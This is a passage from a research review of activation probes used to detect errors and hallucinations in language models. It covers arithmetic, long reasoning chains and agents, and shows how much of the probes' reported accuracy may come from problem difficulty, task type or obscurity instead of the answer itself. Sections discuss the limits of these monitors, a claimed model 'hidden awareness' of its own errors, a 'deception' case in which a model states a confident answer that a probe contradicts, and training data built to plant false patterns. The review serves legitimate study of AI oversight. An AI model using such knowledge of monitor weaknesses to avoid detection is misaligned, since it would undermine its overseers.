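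The labelling instructions partly address this limit by requiring Claude to judge whether an entity is correct in its sentence, not only whether it exists. A real year attached to the wrong event therefore counts as an error. When Claude can't trace an error to one entity, it sometimes labels the whole phrase. Such cases seem to be a minority, since half of the labelled spans are no longer than five tokens and 90 percent are no longer than 13. The researchers found little difference in the probe's performance across dates, people, organisations and other types of entity, but they did not include false relations as a category in that comparison.

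In the retention summary, the probe would have a reasonable chance of flagging an invented survey with an invented publisher. But it might flag nothing if the model cited a real survey, with the right publisher and date, for an 82 percent figure that the survey doesn't contain.

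## Flagging errors in a chain of reasoning

The remaining error in the retention summary is the reasoning step in which the model adds two yearly losses of 18 percent to get 36 percent. A probe could flag this step only by detecting that the reasoning has gone wrong.

### Errors in simple sums

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a very simple reasoning step, adding two three-digit numbers. They gave these problems to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and recorded its activation at the equals sign, just before it writes its answer. One probe used this activation to predict the first digit the model would write, and another used it to predict the first digit of the correct sum. The researchers chose the first digit because nearly all of the model's errors affected it.

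One of their probe designs treats the ten digits as points around a circle:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

digit = 10θ/2π

The two lists of weights turn the activation into a point on a plane, and atan2 gives the angle of that point. An angle of 144 degrees, four tenths of a full turn, means the digit 4. This probe did about as well as a small neural network, while a probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed.

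In the last few layers, the better probes predicted both the model's digit and the correct digit with over 90 percent accuracy, on a dataset balanced between right and wrong answers. If the two predictions disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most versions of this check detected errors with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The model seems to have the right answer available while it writes the wrong one, but the probe might instead be reading the two numbers and adding them itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where a small network could already read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. A probe that could add should have succeeded there, but the sum became readable only in much later layers. Their cautious interpretation is that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the correct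 sum, which the probe refines.

In ordinary use, such a probe would raise many false alarms, because Gemma gets only about 1 percent of these sums wrong. Out of 10,000 sums, a probe that was 95 percent accurate on right and wrong sums alike would flag 99 of the 104 errors, along with 495 correct answers, so five in six flags would be false.

The probes also worked on word problems. Sun and colleagues took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and had the model write each step as an equation. In one problem, the model had to add 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour, and wrote 2,745 instead of 2,645. Probes trained only on bare sums detected errors in these steps with about 85 percent accuracy. When the model could phrase its reasoning freely, the best detector was right 72 percent of the time.

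None of this would catch the error in the retention summary, because 18 plus 18 is 36. The mistake was adding the two losses at all. To detect that, a probe needs to track whether the model is solving the problem correctly, not just whether it adds correctly.

### Intermediate answers in long reasoning

Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, doubt it and try another route. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these intermediate answers to measure correctness at several points in one trace. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. If a chunk had no answer, the researchers merged it with the nearest chunk that had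 one. The probe used the last-layer activation at each chunk's last token to estimate the probability that the chunk's answer was correct.

The table shows results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. MATH and AIME contain competition problems, and AIME's are harder. KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Tested on | AUROC, trained on same dataset | Calibration error | AUROC, trained on MATH | Calibration error |
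|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

When the training and test data came from the same dataset, calibration was good for a raw probe, with errors from 0.01 to 0.14 across six models. The highest AUROC was over 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but this estimate is imprecise because the test contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

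Calibration got much worse when a probe trained on easier problems was tested on AIME. Part of the reason is probably that 77 percent of the model's intermediate answers were correct on MATH and only 35 percent on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH overestimates how many AIME answers are correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because a probe trained on KnowLogic, where 44 percent were correct, had an even larger calibration error of 0.31 on AIME.

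Zhang and colleagues also report that the probe can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69 percent halfway and 79 percent at the end. These figures are hard to interpret, since always predicting "correct" would have been right about 77 percent of the time.

A more serious problem is that models give more wrong intermediate answers on hard questions. A probe could therefore score well by recognizing hard questions, without detecting anything about the reasoning.

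### The case for hidden awareness

Yuan and colleagues claim that models detect their own reasoning errors internally but express confidence in them anyway. Their main evidence comes from Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 held-out mathematics problems, a probe on the last token of the trace predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five sampled answers agreed and 0.67 for asking the model for its confidence. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. About 65 percent of the wrong traces had both a stated confidence of at least 4 and a probe score above 0.5.

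In a separate analysis of 89 traces, the probe scored 0.79 on the first reasoning step, against 0.59 for a word count. Yuan and colleagues describe the probe's score as 98 percent of its performance on the full trace, which was 0.80 in this analysis, not 0.95. With so few traces, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first-step score runs from 0.63 to 0.84.

Results on other models vary widely. On held-out problems, the probe scored 0.74 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.72 on the 1.5B version. The 1.5B probe had scored 0.92 in cross-validation on its 100 training problems, so the study's cross-validation scores may be inflated, including the paper's highest score, 0.977 on a 72B model.

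That 72B model solved only 33 percent of the training problems, while the 3B model solved 53 percent. This odd result suggests that some of the larger model's "wrong" traces may have been cut off or badly formatted, which would be easy to detect at the last token. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found this kind of problem in an earlier experiment. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6 percent of a model's answers to GSM8K questions counted as correct, but with 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers that could be parsed were correct. Many of the original labels had therefore recorded whether the model ran out of tokens.

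To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces on the same problem. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the AUROC calculated this way.

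| Model | AUROC on held-out problems | Problems with both outcomes | d | Approximate same-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.96 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | not reported | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.85 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The effect is modest in three of the five models and nearly absent in the 14B model. It is reversed in the reasoning model, but that result is based on 14 problems and could easily be chance. The probe therefore seems to detect something about individual attempts in some models, but much less than an AUROC of 0.95 suggests.

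"Awareness" of an error is also an odd word for the first-step result, since Yuan and colleagues stress that the signal appears before any error does, so a score at that point can only be a forecast. In the 3B model, the gap between right and wrong traces was largest at the first step, as one would expect if the probe mostly detected hard problems. In the 7B model, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace, which looks more like a response to the reasoning itself.

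### Three things a score can mean

A high score may mean that the problem is hard for the model, that this attempt will fail, or that a particular step is wrong. An ordinary AUROC does not separate the first two. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools over many turns) attempted each task ten times, and solved one nine times and the other once.

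Now take a predictor that never looks at a run and gives each one the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because every run gets the same score. The general relationship is

pooled AUROC = λ × within-task AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUROC

where λ is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run that come from the same task. In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so the pooled figure is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. In the four main collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed, λ was never above 0.0007. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a perfect AUROC doesn't show that the probe detects anything about the attempt.

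Different experiments can separate the three meanings.

| Design | What a good result would show |
|---|---|
| Read only the prompt | The problem is hard for this model |
| Add the probe to a baseline that sees only the question | The activations contain more than the baseline's measure of difficulty |
| Compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem | Something about this attempt predicts failure |
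| Label each step, and compare the probe with a guess based on position | A particular step is wrong |

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the first design. Its probes predict success from activations before the model writes anything, so they give every attempt at a problem the same score. Success was harder to predict from these activations when models reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be right with an AUROC of only 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76.

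### Comparing attempts at the same problem

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, using 192,315 public answers by DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics problems. The predictor used neither the question nor the trace, and scored each answer by how often the model's other attempts at that problem had succeeded. Although 92 percent of problems had only one other attempt, the AUROC was 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported in studies of reasoning probes.

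Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that uses only the first four tokens of a trace. The data contained 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 problems. Across problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough failures and successes, its AUROC was 0.496 and stayed at chance at every position tested up to 512 tokens. Bulut trained a second probe after subtracting each problem's average activation, so that the probe could not rely on problem difficulty. Its AUROC was at most 0.556.

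The small remaining signal came mostly from three problems. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. A probe could detect this early, while a simple length check would detect it once the trace was finished.

These results weaken the claim that a model's first few words reveal whether an attempt will fail. They are less relevant to probes that read a whole trace, such as those used in Yuan and colleagues' same-problem comparison. Zhang and colleagues' data include right and wrong answers within a single trace, which would allow a same-problem test. Bulut predicts that such a test would shrink their results substantially.

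Kirin found more signal within questions. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic puzzles. In 56 percent of the parseable answers in an earlier set, the model had stated the correct conclusion before the line marked as its final answer. A probe that reads up to that line may only be detecting an answer already in the text, a problem that affects many probes described as reading the reasoning before the answer. To avoid this, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens, and only in traces that had not yet given an answer.

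The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On another 1,164 questions, however, a baseline combining token confidence with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. Stronger evidence comes from Kirin's comparisons of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, in which the probe ranked 74 percent of pairs correctly. But there were only 73 pairs, and the same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of the model.

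Kirin also fine-tuned a language model to read the same 48 tokens as text, and this model did about as well as the probe. The probe had found a real signal, but much of it could also be read from the text. This matters for Yuan and colleagues' claim that the signal is hidden, because that claim depends on a baseline that only counts words.

### Very long chains

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which raises the question of how a probe's score should be tracked over time. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, scored every token in seven reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. Scores based on single tokens were too erratic to use, moving by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The researchers got a steadier curve by keeping the highest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal representation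 z:

z̄ₜ = max(z₁, …, zₜ)

The probes had been trained on ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Even with the steadier scores, their AUROC for detecting wrong final answers was only 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, where at least one probe tended to give correct answers higher error scores than wrong ones.

A second classifier uses the shape of the whole curve, including features such as how often the score crosses its own average. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it improved results by about 0.20 on GSM8K and 0.06 on MATH. When trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, it did 0.19 worse, losing nearly all of the gain.

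Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that this classifier was almost as accurate after the first 5 percent of the trace as at the end. They take this to mean that instability in the reasoning shows up almost immediately. The difficulty of the problem is at least as plausible an explanation, because it can be detected from the start and doesn't change as the trace grows.

The largest study of long chains is *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), which collected 144,000 traces on hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe that reads the trace step by step predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A baseline using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracks and how long its sentences are, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77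 on the larger. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful improvement. Most of the apparent advantage of activations over a word count thus seems to disappear when the baseline uses better text features.

### Three ways for a trace to fail

Subhnil and colleagues also asked what kind of failure the probe detects. They repeatedly restarted the model from different points in each failed trace and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Suppose eight continuations from each point give these results:

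| Restart after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that succeed | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Best share from here on | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The second row takes the highest success rate at the current point or any later one:

V*ₜ = max(p̂ₜ, p̂ₜ₊₁, …, p̂_T)

Step 2 looks bad, but the trace partly recovers. Step 4 is the first step where V* falls to 0.1 or below, so that step ruined the trace. If V* is already that low at step 0, the problem is too hard for the model. If V* never falls that low, the trace came close to succeeding, and another attempt might well succeed.

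The table shows how often the probe missed each kind of failure. We count a failure as missed if the probe still gave the answer at least a 50 percent chance of being correct at the end of the trace.

| Kind of failure | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the model | 72% | 80% |
| One step ruined the trace | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe caught near misses far more often than traces ruined by a single step, which are the failures an auditor would most want to find. One possible reason is that near misses contain more signs of doubt than traces in which the model has committed to a wrong approach. A stricter threshold would catch more of the single-step failures but also raise more false alarms.

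The pattern also depends on the probe's training. On the 8B model, the standard probe rated ruined traces as more likely to be correct than near misses in 76 percent of comparisons. A probe trained on the success rates of restarted traces did so in only 40 percent, although it read the same activations. The two probes differed in other ways too, so the training labels may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a low error score from one probe doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as a low score from the other.

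### Finding the step

Showing that a particular step is wrong is the hardest of the three tasks, partly because "wrong" has two meanings. Sun and colleagues labelled a step wrong if its sum was wrong. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step after which the model could no longer recover. A step with a sign error that the model later corrects is wrong only in the first sense.

Ruinous steps tend to come late, typically 70 to 75 percent of the way through the trace. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that looks only at the number of steps L:

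predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

With f at 0.7, for example, the rule picks step 14 in a trace of 21 steps. On the 4B model, this kind of rule came within two steps of the target step 46.9 percent of the time. A probe trained to find that step did so 46.3 percent of the time and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the 8B model, a different probe scored 43 percent and the rule scored 50 percent. Even a hit located the target only roughly, because the allowed window covered up to five steps of at least 400 tokens each.

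Averaging several probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two settings, so the activations may contain some information about the location. Noisy labels may obscure more of it, since the researchers had only 4 to 16 continuations per point and their two sets of labels disagreed about the kind of failure in 84 of 815 shared traces. Subhnil and colleagues could also search for the step by restarting the model, which found it within two steps 80 percent of the time. That figure overstates the search's accuracy, because the search used the same continuations that had defined the right answer. Restarting a model dozens of times also takes a lot of compute, whereas probes are attractive because they need little.

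### Agents that act over many turns

An agent's run is also a chain of reasoning, interspersed with actions and their results. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes can predict an agent's failure early in a run. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, AUROC was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another after a single round. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. The paper pools runs of different tasks, so the early scores could reflect task difficulty. The rise in WebShop is harder to explain this way, although the first search results may also reveal how hard a task is.

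Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the same-task comparison on programming agents. Two open models attempted 500 tasks ten times each, and the researchers applied linear probes to the models' activations after one, three, five and ten turns. Average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the test was sensitive enough to rule out values above about 0.55. Across tasks, a baseline using only the length of the run so far beat the best probe at every checkpoint, by 0.03 to 0.09.

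Failure becomes more predictable later in a run. On the same programming data, predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour reached a within-task AUROC of 0.656 once they had the complete run, when it was too late to stop it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of different quality and found that stopping runs after five turns was worthwhile only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

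*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a probe for finding an agent's mistake after a run. The probe scores each step separately from the activation at the step's last token. Its training labels mark exactly one step per transcript as the failing one, and these steps get extra weight in training because they are rare. The probe then identifies the step with the highest score as the mistake. This design does address which step is wrong, but a fair test would need to include a position rule like the one that beat the mathematics probes. The probe would also select a step in a successful run, so it is useful only once something else has established that the run failed.

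## What the signal measures

Many of the reasoning probes mostly measured how hard a problem was. Probes for false facts have a similar weakness, because false answers also differ from true ones in other ways. For example, they more often concern obscure subjects, so a probe that detected only obscurity would still catch many of them. This may be good enough for a rough alarm, but the alarm would tend to miss errors on easy problems and familiar subjects.

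### Facts, associations and guesses

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides answers into three kinds. A factual association is a correct answer. An associated hallucination is a wrong answer that the model bases on a strong link to the subject that it learned in training. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer that lacks such a link and is close to a guess.

The paper illustrates this with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near the word "Chicago". A model can use this link to complete a true sentence about his career there, but the same link can lead it to write wrongly that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. (The paper's example of a true completion is that he studied in Chicago, but he taught there.) By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may still give Portland as her birthplace.

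To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens, so that information about the name could no longer reach the position where the model writes its answer. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and KL is the divergence that Obeso and colleagues used to keep their adapted models close to the originals. Suppose a model gives Chicago 90 percent and all other cities 10 percent, and blocking changes this to 50 and 50. The formula gives a divergence of 0.10. If the probabilities start at 55 and 45 percent instead, the divergence is about 0.001. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. This cutoff is strict because some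 correct answers also fall below it, so the unassociated group probably includes errors with a moderately strong link.

The tests asked only for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers trained detectors to separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table shows the detectors' AUROC.

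| What the detector uses | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

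On Llama, the detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. The method in the last row uses only the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, yet it scores within 0.06 of the best Llama probe on unassociated hallucinations. Much of a probe's performance on these hallucinations could therefore come from recognizing obscure names.

The activations suggest why guesses are easy to spot. At layer 25 of Llama, the last-token activations of unassociated hallucinations still resembled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations. When the model retrieves little about a person, the activation mostly reflects the prompt's wording, which is the same for everyone. Associated hallucinations don't share a pattern like this, and their activations overlap with those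 of correct answers.

This supports the paper's claim that internal states mostly reflect recall. But 0.69 is still clearly better than guessing, so the activations also contain some information about which recalled answers are wrong. The last-token probe read only the final layer, and a probe on a middle layer might narrow the gap, though the gap is large.

### Why famous subjects matter

In the Llama data, 94 percent of answers about the least popular people were unassociated hallucinations and 1 percent were associated ones. For the most popular people, the figures were 34 and 14 percent. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1 percent of the errors about the least popular people and 29 percent of the errors about the most popular.

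If users mostly ask about well-known people, places and companies, a test set full of obscure names will overstate how many of the model's errors a probe would catch. The errors it misses would also be unusually hard for users to notice, because they sound familiar and the model states them with high confidence. But even for the most popular people, guesses outnumbered associated errors by more than two to one, so there would still be many errors a probe could catch.

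### Planting false patterns in training data

Page views only roughly indicate what a model has learned. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled what small language models learned by inventing 20,000 people and training the models on texts about half of them. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the attribute was random.

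The researchers then asked the models where people were born. Some questions were about people from the training texts, and others were about people invented by changing a middle name. Some detectors separated the two sets of answers well when surnames carried no information, but all of them, including linear probes, got worse as ρ increased, and most were of little use at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, in the same way.

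This tests whether the model encountered a person in training, not whether a statement is true. When the surname nearly determines the birthplace, the model can infer the birthplace without recalling the person, even one it encountered in training. Its computation can then be almost the same for real and invented entries, which leaves a probe little to detect. The result therefore supports the view that probes depend on signs of recall.

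In ordinary models, nobody knows the strength of such patterns. Wang and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia, using the overlap between articles that mention something in the question and articles that mention the model's answer:

J = (articles that mention both)/(articles that mention either)

One question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. A model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer's overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.079, and the right answer's was 0.010. On questions like this, every detector got worse as the overlap increased, for both GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

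Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified kind of model, that learning a strong pattern well enough to generalize makes the model confident about unseen cases that fit the pattern. A model could avoid this by memorizing each training example separately, but then it would learn no patterns. The theorem covers detectors that use a model's confidence but not probes, so the evidence against probes comes only from the experiments.

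### When the type of task predicts the error

A detector can also exploit differences between the tasks in a benchmark. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) re-examined ReDeEP, a leading detector for answers that depart from supplied documents. ReDeEP combines a measure of how much certain attention heads draw on the documents with a measure of how much the feed-forward networks alter the result. The second measure is meant to indicate use of knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

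ReDeEP's reported scores come from RAGTruth, which mixes three tasks. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 percent of its texts written from structured data, 52 percent of its answers to questions and 46 percent of its summaries. A classifier can gain from these differences just by identifying the task. In an invented example with similar rates, the classifier gives every text written from structured data a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0.

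| Task | Hallucinated | Sound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from data | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Answering questions | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Summarizing | 40 | 60 | 0 |

There are 180 × 120 = 21,600 pairs of one hallucinated and one sound answer. The classifier ranks 9,900 pairs correctly, ranks 900 backwards, and ties on the other 10,800, each of which counts as half a correct ranking. Its AUROC is therefore (9,900 + 5,400)/21,600 = 0.71, even though it uses no information about individual answers and its AUROC within each task would be 0.50.

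Dubanowska and colleagues applied this rule to the real data and got 0.712. Two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.733 and 0.746, and a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's scored 0.704. The rule matches about nine tenths of ReDeEP's advantage over guessing. This match doesn't prove that ReDeEP uses the task type, but its results within each task suggest that it detects little else. One version scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on texts written from data, where it tended to rank answers backwards. A probe could detect the task, since a linear classifier using a single activation perfectly identified the prompts for writing from data, which contain JSON, a format for structured data.

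Simple linear probes did somewhat better within tasks, scoring 0.64 to 0.69, so the activations contained some signal. But a probe trained on RAGTruth scored only 0.51 on answers to SQuAD questions.

The wording of supplied answers can inflate scores in a similar way. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four datasets, including TruthfulQA and HaluEval, while methods based on sampling several answers scored no higher than 0.541. The probes may still have relied on clues in the text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word comparison scored almost perfectly on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, though the two studies may have prepared the data differently. Across the four datasets with supplied answers, the word comparison accounted for 81 percent of the variation in detectors'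 scores, compared with 8 percent where models wrote their own answers.

### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

Even in a test without clues of this kind, a probe trained on correctness could learn to detect the model's own judgement instead, because models tend to endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones when asked to assess them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from judgement by collecting wrong answers that a model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected. When the model's judgement was confident, directions found from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones.

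The pattern appeared in both mathematics and factual recall, and it extended to two other sets of questions without refitting. This weakens the common argument that a probe which works on new topics must have found something general about truth, because self-judgement can also carry over to new topics.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes fitted only on examples where the model complies with its instructions. Such examples can't teach a probe to distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, and testing on held-out data of the same kind won't show which one the probe has learned. The probe may later fail even though a different linear probe could still read the truth from the same activations, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. To find out what a probe measures, researchers need test cases where the possible targets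 differ.

### Evidence for a shared signal

However, probes pick up more than accidents of a dataset. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models make on questions they can answer. They counted an answer as known if the model gave it in all six attempts. They then changed the prompt, for example by telling the model to be truthful, imitating a hesitant user, or describing a weak student who only needs to pass a test. Models then gave wrong answers to 4 to 14 percent of the questions whose answers they had known, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. When told to be truthful and accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

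Different types of prompt often caused different errors. For any two types, only 29 to 47 percent of the errors that occurred under either occurred under both. Yet a linear probe trained on errors from one type performed within 5 percent of one trained on the type used for testing, so the errors seem to have something in common inside the model. This transfer is much easier than the one that failed for Dubanowska and colleagues, because the model and the source of the questions stayed the same.

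Simhi and colleagues also checked that these errors differ from ignorance. They steered the model by pushing its activations away from the average for wrong answers and towards the average for correct ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7 percent of those on questions the model had never answered correctly. Failing to retrieve a known fact may leave a trace that a probe can detect, while smoothly recalling a false association may not. This would reconcile the result with the poor scores on associated hallucinations, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of error directly.

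In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe's confidence comes from the same parts of the model as the answer. Their probe reads the last layer's activations at the end of a question and predicts what share of the model's answers will be correct. They used causal tracing, as Pradhan and Goley did with the analyst's words, but erased the question's subject instead of adding noise. If the same parts produce both, restoring the activations at one location should recover the probe's confidence and the probability of the correct answer by the same fraction.

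Suppose erasing the subject lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0 and the confidence from 0.9 to 0.1. A restoration that brings the confidence halfway back, to 0.5, should then also bring the probability halfway back, to 0.4. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the probability between locations. The researchers also switched off one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. Accuracy and confidence moved together more than chance would predict in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the fit was looser, explaining a median of 33 percent of the variation.

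This is good evidence that the probe detects the process of answering rather than a separate calculation of doubt, but weaker evidence that it detects whether the answer is true. The restoration test left out questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5 percent or less, so it excluded the model's most confident mistakes. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in some of those cases the probe may be tracking the process that produces the wrong answer. A probe that measured only the strength of recall would behave the same way.

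The signal doesn't have to be a model's knowledge about itself, since probes also work on text that another model wrote. In *Grounding Probes*, removing one model's text from the probe's training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02.

### Disagreement without lying

When a probe flags an answer that the model gives confidently, this does not necessarily mean that the model knows the truth and is hiding it. Liu and colleagues give the example "Is Sting a police officer?". The language model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent, while the probe gives that answer only a 10 percent chance of being correct.

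They sort disagreements between the probe and the model's answers into three types. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others. They call a disagreement "deception" only when the model and the probe are both confident and only the probe is right, and they stress that even this doesn't establish an intent to mislead. Such cases were frequent in only one of their three datasets, where the probe also made many errors.

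The probe and the model's answers each had information that the other lacked. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than either alone in four of six tests. For GPT-J on science questions, the model's answers were right 84.1 percent of the time, the probe 88.6 percent and the average 90.5 percent. If the probe simply read a truth that the model was concealing, adding the model's answers would not have improved its accuracy.

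The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 points on the third. So some of the apparent hidden knowledge came from the probe's training on the task. GPT2-XL and GPT-J are old models, and disagreements between probes and answers in current models may divide differently among the three types.

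A model's stated confidence can also diverge from a probe's output because it may express commitment to an answer rather than an estimate that the answer is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which models answered a question, reported their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness.

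### True, false or unknown

Most truth probes have only two classes, so they label a statement true or false even when the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a third class, "neither". Let K be what the model has learned. A statement φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold, false if P(not φ | K) reaches a threshold, and neither if both fall short. The paper's example is the false claim that the city of Bissau is in Congo. A person can check a map and label the claim false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for either label. Training a probe on the label "false" then teaches it to classify claims the model knows nothing about as false.

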